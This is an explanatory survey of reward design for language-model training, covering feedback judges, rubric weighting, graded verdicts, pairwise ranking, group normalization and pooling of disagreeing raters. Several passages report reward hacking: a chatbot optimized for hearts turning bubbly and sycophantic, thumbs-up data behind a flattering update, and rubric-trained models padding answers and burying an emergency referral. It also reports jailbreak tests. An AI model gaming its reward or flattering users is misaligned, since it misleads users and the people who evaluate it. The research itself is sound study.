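Wang and colleagues tested in training whether directive content adds anything to a scalar reward. Their system extracts two things from each reply. For the evaluative part, it queries the judge several times and uses the majority of the +1, 0 and −1 votes as the reward. (The number of votes can be small. In the settings they list for general-purpose agents, it is three for agents that operate a graphical interface and one for all the others.)

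For the directive part, the judge first decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how probable the model now finds each possible next word at every point in the answer it had already written. Words that the hint makes more probable get a positive advantage, and words that it makes less probable get a negative one. For a candidate word-piece v, the advantage is

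$$A_v = w_v\,\operatorname{clip}\bigl(\log p_{\text{hint}}(v)-\log p(v),\,-1,\,1\bigr)$$

where p is the probability without the hint, "clip" stops any single word from dominating the update, and w_v gives more weight to words the model was already likely to use. The combined method adds this word-by-word training to the scalar reward, with equal weight.

By default, the system considers only the four candidate words that the model rated most probable without the hint. If a cook writes that kidney beans need boiling first, the hint can promote "boil" at a given point only if "boil" was already among those four. Wang and colleagues also generate three hints per reply and keep the one that least changes the model's list of likely words. Both choices make training more stable, but they favour corrections close to what the model might have written anyway.

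The users were simulated by another language model, Qwen3-32B, and the tasks came from a set of school mathematics problems. A student wanted help with homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Each session began with a fixed message that didn't reveal the preference. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the model's first response satisfied the user three times running. They also tried Mem0 and Cognee, two tools that give a model a memory of earlier sessions without retraining it. The averages over five runs were:

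| Method | Three users training one model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar and hints combined | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 |
| Scalar alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Adding hints to the scalar saved almost four sessions when the users shared a model, so the scalar had omitted something useful. The saving was similar for all three users. Yet hints alone took twice as long as the scalar alone. Wang and colleagues say this is because the judge can score most replies, but only some contain a correction. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" reinforces what the model did but produces no hint.

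Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, because the hints helped only when the system chose and applied them carefully. In a test with a larger trained model, the combined method took about 12.5 sessions with the usual selection of hints, but 16.1 when the system picked among the candidates at random, slightly longer than the scalar alone at 15.8. With the original model, considering two candidate words at each point instead of four raised the combined method's average from 10.3 to 20.2. When each user had a separate model, the combined method barely beat the memory tools, which don't change the model's weights.

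The experiment defined satisfaction crudely. The student's preference counted as violated if an answer contained features such as bold text, numbered lists or a boxed result. Grading comments under 100 tokens counted as too short. For the teacher, friendliness meant warm phrases such as "well done!". In one example, "Correct answer: 189 hours" became several paragraphs of praise and emoji, including congratulations for not dividing by four. A teacher might like that, but warm praise for a wrong solution would also count as friendly.

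These preferences were also unusually easy to learn from a scalar. Each user objected to the same few features session after session, so repeated scores of −1 could eventually reveal the problem. Real users may complain about a date in one conversation and a missing step in the next. Losing the reason would then probably set learning back by more than the four sessions measured here.

### How often people give feedback

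Three groups of researchers have looked for feedback in WildChat and reached very different figures. Peng and colleagues found it in about 18% of follow-up messages. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify 26.51% of all user messages as renewed attempts with feedback, 4.77% as repeats without feedback and 1.25% as praise. Without the opening requests, which can't be reactions to a reply, these come to about 36%, 7% and 2% of follow-ups. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second messages.

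Liu and colleagues' sample is small, but much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as feedback. They count rephrased requests and requests for missing information, so "Could you label the y-axis?" would be a sign that the first plot fell short. Peng and colleagues looked for explicit reactions. The choice affects the reward because the same message can be a complaint under one definition and an ordinary next step under the other.

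Praise is rare by every count, so a reward based on what people write consists largely of complaints unless the judge also counts a user moving on as success. One-click reactions can be even rarer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, often to end a conversation warmly.

### How well a judge reads them

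Liu and colleagues compared labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with their own. When labeling whole conversations, the model matched their positive, negative or no-feedback label for 55.4% of messages, up from only 30% with an earlier prompt. It also missed nearly two-thirds of the messages that contained feedback. The human annotators agreed with each other fairly well, so unclear messages don't fully explain the model's errors. Newer models appear to do better. Peng and colleagues checked 200 labels from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by hand and found most of its positive and negative labels correct.

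Some replies fit more than one label. In five of the 443 messages that Liu and colleagues annotated, the user did two things at once, such as praising an answer and then asking the model to continue from step 17. They chose a label for these using a fixed order of priority. Such cases were too rare in their data to distort the totals much, but a judge that must choose one verdict will always lose one of the two things the user did.

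A judge can also read a reply correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the answer. People complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with requests they should have refused. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find unjustified complaints about refusals and corrected about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of a dataset of about 186,000. They then trained a reward model to predict users' satisfaction. On test pairs where refusal was right, it chose the refusal 90.4% of the time, against 28.5% without the corrections. But the corrections also made it less accurate on harmless requests, where it chose the helpful answer 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

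A complaint may also be valid only for the person who made it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, that reply is a good reason to change the recipe for them but not for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out feedback that should apply to all users who ask the same question, and it kept only 47.9%. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of its decisions. If the verdict is just −1, the training algorithm can't tell the vegan's objection from a complaint that would apply to everyone, such as that the recipe left out the pasta.

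### Whether training on replies helps

The simplest approach uses only whether the feedback was positive or negative. Liu and colleagues trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Vicuna, to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those they had criticized. Mistral improved on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions. Vicuna hardly changed on MT-Bench and did worse on WildBench, which uses longer and more complicated requests from real users.

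Liu and colleagues then tried using the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the criticized answers, given either the original request alone or the request and the user's complaint. With complaints taken from WildChat, Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench after training on the rewrites that used the complaint, against 6.38 for those that didn't. On WildBench, the rewrites that used the complaint led to a lower score, 23.4 against 28.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to anticipate unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following detailed instructions.

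Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that such results may also be disappointing because the judges don't recognize the improvement. From their planted errors, they selected cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error with feedback but not without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer in only 54.6% of these cases, and otherwise preferred the faulty answer or called a tie. For revisions by the smaller Qwen model, it preferred the corrected answer in 80.9% of cases, presumably because Qwen's failures were easier to spot. In real conversations, it preferred the apparently corrected answer less often, in 34% of cases for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. These figures are less certain because human checkers often disagreed about which answers had been corrected.

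This fits one of Liu and colleagues' results. When they compared the two kinds of rewrite directly, a reward model given only the original request scored the informed version higher 19% of the time. When the model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. The complaint added information about what a good answer would be. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train models on the feedback, so they haven't shown that better evaluation would turn Liu and colleagues' losses into gains.

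Other studies report more consistent benefits. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B directly on the words of follow-up messages in 14,000 real conversations, without a verdict. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on hard mathematics and programming questions rose from 14.0 to 15.5. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations, the helpfulness gain was only 1.4 points and the score on hard questions fell slightly. Peng and colleagues' larger reward model scored 69.7% on a test of choosing correct answers over attractively written wrong ones, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model they included. On another standard test, it scored 86.0%, while the best of the others scored 95.1%.

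Han and colleagues tested feedback training on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version of the model. They trained a reward model to predict heart reactions and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. A small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The model became bubblier and, when optimized strongly for hearts, learned to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" Hearts reflect something people value, since new users who gave more of them were more likely to return the following week. But a heart leaves out even more than a written reply does, and similar thumbs-up data contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

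Jin and colleagues come closest to separating the value of the user's words from the value of more training. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite answers that users had criticized, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. An OpenAI model judged the results against ChatGPT's original answers, taking each user's past conversations into account. Before this training, the model won 32.5% of the comparisons. It won 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the user's feedback, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used the feedback. The feedback therefore helped, but 13.8 points of the 19.5-point gain came without it.

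Even that result depended on another scalar, the reward model score that Jin and colleagues used to help select which of the users' corrections to train on. They discarded any rewrite that scored below the original answer, then filtered the remaining examples for quality. Without these steps, learning from the users' feedback improved results on the user-based test by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points after filtering.

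## Setting criteria, weights and scales

When a judge scores users' replies, the users choose what to mention. With a rubric, the developer chooses the criteria before the model has answered anyone. The developer also decides how much weight each criterion carries, whether the judge gives true/false verdicts or grades, and whether it scores answers one at a time or compares them. The training algorithm then rescales the result.

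### Choosing the criteria

Suppose a patient asks a model how to take a painkiller, and the rubric has three criteria: the answer gives the correct dose, mentions side effects, and advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts. The wording of these criteria affects the reward. Zhang and colleagues told their judges to mark a criterion True only if the answer meets every part of it, but to treat examples after "such as" or "including" as optional. Under that rule, an answer that mentions only nausea would meet the criterion "mentions side effects, including stomach bleeding". If the developer merged the dose and side-effect criteria, an answer with the right dose and no side effects would earn nothing for the dose.

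A criterion can also require too little. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, so an answer with both edits could score higher than the original. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test made almost no difference, because no criterion penalised it.

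### Weights and compensation

Most rubric rewards are weighted sums. If criterion k has weight w_k, and z_k is 1 when the judge's verdict is True and 0 when it is False, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, so a True verdict lowers the reward. The denominator includes only the positive weights, so an answer with every desirable feature and no faults scores 1.

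Suppose a rubric gives the correct dose a weight of 5, listing side effects a weight of 3, and advice to see a doctor a weight of 2. An answer with only the correct dose scores 5/10, or 0.5. An answer with the wrong dose and both other items scores (3 + 2)/10, which is also 0.5. The second answer could harm the patient, but training treats the two as equally good. Points from some criteria make up for failure on another, which is called compensation. A rubric usually offers many more reward levels than a pass/fail check, but as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out, there are fewer levels when different combinations add up to the same total. In this example, eight combinations of verdicts give only seven rewards.

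Weights of 6, 3 and 1 would separate these two answers, giving them scores of 0.6 and 0.4. But the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues used had 7 to 20 criteria, and in a list that long several minor items can again outweigh the dose. A developer could prevent this by giving the dose more weight than all the minor items together. Even that doesn't determine what the model will learn, because criteria also differ in difficulty. A model can easily add "see a doctor" to every answer, while getting doses right takes knowledge it may not have. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that when one goal is much easier than another, training may pursue the easy one even if the hard one has a larger weight. The paper's remedy is to reward the easy goal only after the answer reaches a threshold on the hard one.

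*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also measured the effect of compensation in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with several versions of the reward, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the resulting models on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept the physicians' criteria out of training.

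| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions that void them | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
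| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote four times as much as before, and in one emergency its advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters of other material. Neither changing the weights nor limiting the length helped. Keeping the wording of the criteria but grouping them, so that a response had to meet all the criteria in a group together, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Giving each response a single overall score against the whole list, the other method that Gunjal and colleagues tried, also recovered about a third.

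Partial credit within groups worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, so strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Under all the better rewards, no criterion earns a fixed number of points by itself. No model trained on them came close to the untrained model's appropriateness, though the untrained model scored well partly because its answers were short and cautious. Points from different groups still add up, so padding an answer still raises its reward. The damage also depends on the task. In writing, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers could not say why.

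### Requirements that other points cannot offset

A developer can also make some criteria compulsory. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper about questions on images, divides criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Making the correct dose essential would leave the first painkiller answer at 0.5 and reduce the second to 0. Similarly, in *V-Rubrics* (2026), one confirmed serious fault cancels the credit that the answer earned elsewhere.

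The Huawei model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 tests than models the team trained on final answers alone. The criteria, the judge and the scoring all differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the compulsory criteria contributed.

Compulsory criteria can leave a model with nothing to learn from. If all eight answers in a group give the wrong dose, they all score zero, even if one is slightly off and another is ten times too high. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put every criterion into a single group, all the answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of its answer groups. A judge's mistakes also do more damage. If it wrongly rejects the dose in a perfect answer, the answer loses half its reward under the weighted sum and all of it if the dose is compulsory.

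### True/false or graded verdicts

A dose is usually right or wrong, but a warning about side effects can be thorough, vague or something in between. If the judge rates each painkiller criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it met or unmet, the number of possible rewards rises from 7 to 99.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether finer verdicts improve training. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, with eight answers to each question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-120b then graded the trained models on four test sets, which gave 16 matched comparisons.

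They measured the share of pairs of answers with the same reward and the share of uniform groups, in which every answer gets the same reward. In the earlier group of eight, six answers earned 0.8, so 15 of the 28 pairs tie, or 53.6%. With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs tied, and 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of trained model, judge and subject, and the share of uniform groups in seven.

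Models trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons. A fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 16 about 23% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence. The results with the stronger judge are more persuasive, since models trained on ratings scored higher in seven of its eight comparisons, compared with three of eight for the smaller judge. Most of the gains were small. The largest with the stronger judge was from 0.557 to 0.589, on a test of research questions. In a further experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on ratings gave higher scores in three of four comparisons.

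The ratings were not consistently more accurate than the true/false verdicts. Zhang and colleagues checked the judges against three stronger models, which can also be wrong, taking a majority vote for verdicts and an average for ratings. By this measure, gpt-oss-20b was less accurate with ratings in all four settings, although its ratings were the ones that most reliably improved training. In seven of eight settings, its critiques and those of the smaller judge also supported ratings less often than true/false verdicts. Ratings looked more stable when the researchers repeated the question, but this is partly because a change from 7 to 6 counts as only a tenth of a change from True to False.

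A less accurate judge can still be more useful for group-relative training, which depends on differences between answers to the same question. If a judge rates every answer one point too high, the advantages are the same as with correct ratings. But if a judge correctly gives all eight answers in a group the same verdict, the model learns nothing from them, even if some met the criterion much better than others.

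Zhang and colleagues also compared having the judge write a critique before its verdict, after its verdict, or not at all. A critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Writing the critique after the verdict scored highest or tied for highest in 12 of the 16 settings, including all eight with the smaller judge. They suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it.

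With the smaller judge, training worked best when the written critique came after the score and so could not affect the reward. Fewer ties can't explain this result. When this judge graded medical answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, putting the critique last trained the better model even though it produced more tied pairs (43.7%, compared with 36.3% when the critique came first).

Developers can save money by asking the judge about all the criteria in one call, but this made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. For Qwen3-1.7B's scientific answers, the share of tied pairs rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and in a third of all groups, every answer now received the same score. The stronger judge was affected much less. Overall, models trained with one call for all criteria scored higher than those trained with separate calls in only six of the 16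 comparisons.

### Scoring or comparing

A wide scale is useful only if the judge uses it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two-thirds of the pairs tied.

Landesberg then gave GPT-5 two answers at a time and asked which was better. On a matched set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels had not, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so the model could often distinguish between answers it had scored equally. Choosing between two answers by direct comparison achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice, up from 21.1% with scores. However, the set included some very easy pairs, and the advantage did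 not hold in every test with four answers.

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated moon-landing game where the true reward is known. Two Google models judged 2,046 descriptions of landing attempts by scoring each from 0 to 10, comparing them in pairs, or ranking a whole group. Comparing and ranking were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than scoring. The stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, ordered 55.3% of pairs correctly with scores and 65.7% with rankings, counting ties as half right. Its scores bunched near the ends of the scale, with 274 descriptions receiving a 0 and 731 a 9. Half of its scored pairs tied, compared with 2.7% of its ranked pairs.

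Gemini 3.5 Flash was better at ranking attempts than a cheaper model from the same family but worse at scoring them, so a more capable judge doesn't necessarily give better scores. When two attempts were nearly equal, every method was close to guessing. Descriptions of a spacecraft are much simpler than medical advice. Some of the judges' errors were also defensible. For example, the game gave no landing bonus to craft that stood still on the pad with their engines firing slightly, but the judges' instructions didn't mention this rule.

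Rankings can also replace scores in training. *RankBuffer* (2026) converts ranks into evenly spaced rewards, so that four answers would receive −1, −1/3, +1/3 and +1. A Qwen3-8B model trained this way beat models trained on separate scores in four tests. Its lead over the best of them was large on AlpacaEval 2 (82.8 against 74.2) but small on a writing test (67.3 against 66.1). The same Qwen model judged the answers in both training and testing, so part of the lead may come from fitting that judge's scoring more closely.

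Ranking has other advantages. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), judging all the answers together reduced the variance of repeated rewards from 0.026 to 0.016. *RRC* (2026) found that a reward model scoring answers separately tended to give near-certain verdicts, which hid differences between similar answers. But comparing pairs takes more computation than scoring single answers, and *EvoRS* (2026) warns that the order of the answers can influence the judge.

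Evenly spaced rewards, like the law school ranking, don't show how large the differences are. Suppose three answers give the correct dose with slightly different wording, and a fourth recommends ten times that dose. The fourth gets the lowest reward, but the gap between the third and fourth rewards is the same as the gap between the second and third.

### How training rescales the result

A judge that does record the size of a difference may do so for nothing, because standard group-relative training divides by the spread of the rewards. Compare two groups of four answers:

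| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.8025 | 0.0043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.303 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

The best answer in the first group leads by 0.01, which could easily be an error by the judge, while the best answer in the second leads by 0.7. Training reinforces these two answers by almost exactly the same amount. Some implementations, including RankBuffer's, calculate the standard deviation slightly differently and get −0.5 and +1.5, but the values are still the same for both groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that when a group has only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which one scored higher.

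Several variants of the method avoid this. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its spread. RLOO also skips the division and compares each answer with the average of the others. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups whose rewards are all equal. DeepSeek-V3.2 also dropped the division, according to Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA. Without the division, the leading answers in the two groups above would have advantages of 0.0075 and 0.525, so the second would be reinforced 70 times as strongly.

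Whether dropping the division improves the trained model seems to depend on the reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows mathematically that dividing makes updates noisiest on prompts where rewards vary least. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when a reward model gave noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were rare and reliable. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events and found that the division made its stated probabilities too extreme but had little effect on the accuracy of its top predictions.

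Other results favour the division. In *RankBuffer*'s tests, Dr. GRPO did worse than ordinary GRPO on all four benchmarks, though the two may also differ in how they treat the length of answers. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model to use software tools. Without the division, it learned to make correct requests just as well but didn't learn the required format.

Losing the size of differences matters most when bad outcomes are rare and severe. Yu compares an option that always earns 0 with one that earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The second loses 1.1 on average but wins 90% of comparisons, so training on comparisons favours it. Group-relative training with the division also led to the second option in all 20 runs, and only the version without the division led to the first. Training could favour a model that gives slightly clearer advice nine times in ten and dangerous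 advice the tenth time for the same reason.

GDPO, the NVIDIA team's method, rescales each criterion separately before adding the results. This can preserve differences between answers whose totals are equal, but it also changes what the weights mean. In a group of eight, an answer gets 2.65 times a criterion's weight if it alone meets the criterion, but exactly the weight if half the group does. The method also doesn't always break ties. Suppose a group contains only the two painkiller answers that scored 0.5. The answer with the correct dose gets +5 for the dose, −3 for side effects and −2 for the missing advice. Its total is zero, and so is the other answer's.

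Finer numbers can help a model learn from differences that would otherwise disappear in ties, but they don't add criteria. The painkiller rubric has no criterion for warning people with kidney disease, so neither 0 to 10 ratings nor dropping the division would reward an answer for including that warning. A judge comparing whole answers might notice the warning and prefer that answer, but the reason would still be lost.

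## Combining people who disagree

A warning about kidney disease is clutter to most people who ask about a painkiller, but vital to a few. Training usually combines everyone's replies or ratings into one reward, so the result depends on how the combining method treats people who want different things.

### The majority and the mean

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose ten students compare answer A, which leaves the grant out, with answer B, which includes it. Six come from well-off families and find A 1 point better because it is shorter. The other four could have received the grant, and A is 5 points worse for each of them.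 A majority vote favours A by six to four, but A's mean advantage over B is (6 × 1 − 4 × 5)/10, or −1.4, which favours B.

Neither number shows that there are two groups. The mean would be the same if all ten students had found A worse by 1.4 points, and the vote would be the same if ten students who hardly cared had split six to four by chance. A developer who knew about the groups might avoid the choice by having the chatbot mention the grant only to students who might qualify.

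Unlike the vote, the mean also requires assuming that one student's 5 points count five times as much as another's 1. But people use rating scales differently, and anyone who exaggerates gains influence.

On the three-valued scale for replies, the mean works much like a vote. If the six students say thanks and the four complain, A earns +1 six times and −1 four times, an average of +0.2. The average would be the same however desperate the complaints were, because no reply can score below −1.

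### Why pooled comparisons act like a Borda count

Conventional reward models mostly learn from comparisons, using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a single score r and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A six-to-four split in favor of response A then implies that A is slightly better and that people choose somewhat erratically.

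Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model never receives, such as family income in the Pell Grant case. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives.

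With only two answers, this is a majority vote, but adding a third can change the result. Suppose C is a rambling version of B. All ten students like C less than B, but the four who need the grant still prefer C to A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

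B now comes first, although six of the ten still prefer A. The four students benefit, but only because a bad answer happened to be in the data. If that answer had been a rambling version of A instead, A would have stayed ahead.

The size of the four students' loss doesn't affect the result, because they would have voted the same way if A had been only a tenth of a point worse for them. So no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved. They add that ignoring strength of feeling is sometimes a safeguard, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

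*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count. The theorem does not cover a judge that scores replies one at a time. In that case, the pooled result is an average, like the +0.2 above, of whatever the scale can record.

### Learning a distribution of scores

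Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer, either as a mean and variance or as probabilities for a set of possible scores. A wide distribution means that people may judge the answer very differently.

The test used data from Anthropic in which some comparisons recorded the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model was trained without labels showing which criterion each comparison used. With the mean-and-variance version of the model, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The drop showed that information affecting the comparisons was missing.

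They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. For the model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, the rate was 32.1% when they ranked answers by the average of the distribution, and 13.4% when they ranked by a score near the very bottom of it. That model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with both rankings, two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

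Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether reward models can identify pairs of answers that people disagree about. On one dataset, a standard reward model scored 0.458 and the original mean-and-variance method scored 0.549, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version that also learned from ties and from how strongly each person preferred an answer scored 0.615, which is still weak.

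Another weakness is that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the model's estimates, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves its predicted choices unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved that two extra labels per answer are enough, one for whether the answer clears a low bar of quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. In their experiments, reward models or model judges supplied these labels, so the estimate of how much people disagree depended partly on model outputs.

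A mean and a variance also describe only a single peak. For the ten students, that peak would be near −1.4, a score that none of them gave. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, examined answers that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and found separate clusters of ratings for 28% of them. Their reward model can represent several peaks because it generates many scores for each answer, each by gradually refining random noise. It gave several peaks for 63% of the answers that had both high and low human ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by no more than a point. A language model trained with it scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for one trained with the better of two ordinary reward models. To get a reward for training, however, they averaged the samples into one number.

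*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) keeps track of who made each judgment. It models each person with a reward function built from a few shared components, then selects a jury from these simulated people.

### Noise, needs and values

Even a perfect distribution wouldn't explain why people disagree. Some disagreement is noise, as when a tired rater misreads an answer. Some comes from different needs. A vegan and a meat-eater want different pasta recipes, but they could agree on which recipe suits whom. People can also disagree over values, for example about whether a chatbot should help design a video game in which players overthrow the US government.

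Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response. Collecting more ratings averages out noise, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled comparisons still rank answers by average benefit if the noise is similar for every answer. When people disagree because their needs differ, more context about each person helps, so that a vegan gets a vegan recipe. Neither remedy will settle a conflict of values, because someone still has to decide whose priorities count.

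In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined why people disagreed in two datasets where several people had judged the same pairs of answers. People disagreed about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, the length of the answers played a part in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. For example, when asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt. Factual errors and similar faults, which some raters may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore doesn't look like carelessness, but the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and agreed only moderately with one another about them.

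Experiments can separate the kinds of disagreement more directly. If people change their minds when they see the same pair again, that is noise. If a disagreement disappears once everyone knows who is asking and why, it came from different needs. If people agree about each quality of two answers but still prefer different answers, they are weighing the qualities differently, which suggests a difference in taste or values.

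*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell different tastes from noise. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models, and any two agreed only 53.9% of the time on average, barely more than chance. For six of the seven, the overall choice closely followed at least one quality they had also judged, such as engagement, and that quality varied from reader to reader. The paper also points to three pairs on which all seven agreed, though coin tosses would produce about one such pair in 60. Different tastes are a plausible explanation, but noise could account for a good part of the disagreement, since no student judged a pair twice and someone who likes a story may credit it with every quality.

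### The priorities a model judge adds

A model judge may have preferences that the people it stands in for don't share. When people were divided over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous requests, it scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked what the user meant 6.94. Both are reasonable ways to handle ambiguity, but training on these scores would discourage a model from asking.

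To find where such preferences come from, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated what a judge perceives from what it prioritizes. They gave 21 language models 50,013 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. They also asked, separately, which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth or factual accuracy. With each attribute question asked in both orders, this took 182.7 million calls. For each judge, they then fitted the weights that best predicted its overall choices:

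$$P(\text{judge prefers A})=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_{k=1}^{87} w_k d_k\Bigr)$$

Here d_k is +1 if the judge found more of attribute k in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and b is a constant. The weights resemble those in a rubric, but the researchers inferred them from the judge's behaviour. The weights don't necessarily describe how the model works internally.

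Judges often agreed on how two answers differed but disagreed about which was better. In one example, 19 judges compared two home workout plans. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers found A more insightful, but eight preferred A overall and eleven preferred B. Across the dataset, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that Cao and colleagues could use.

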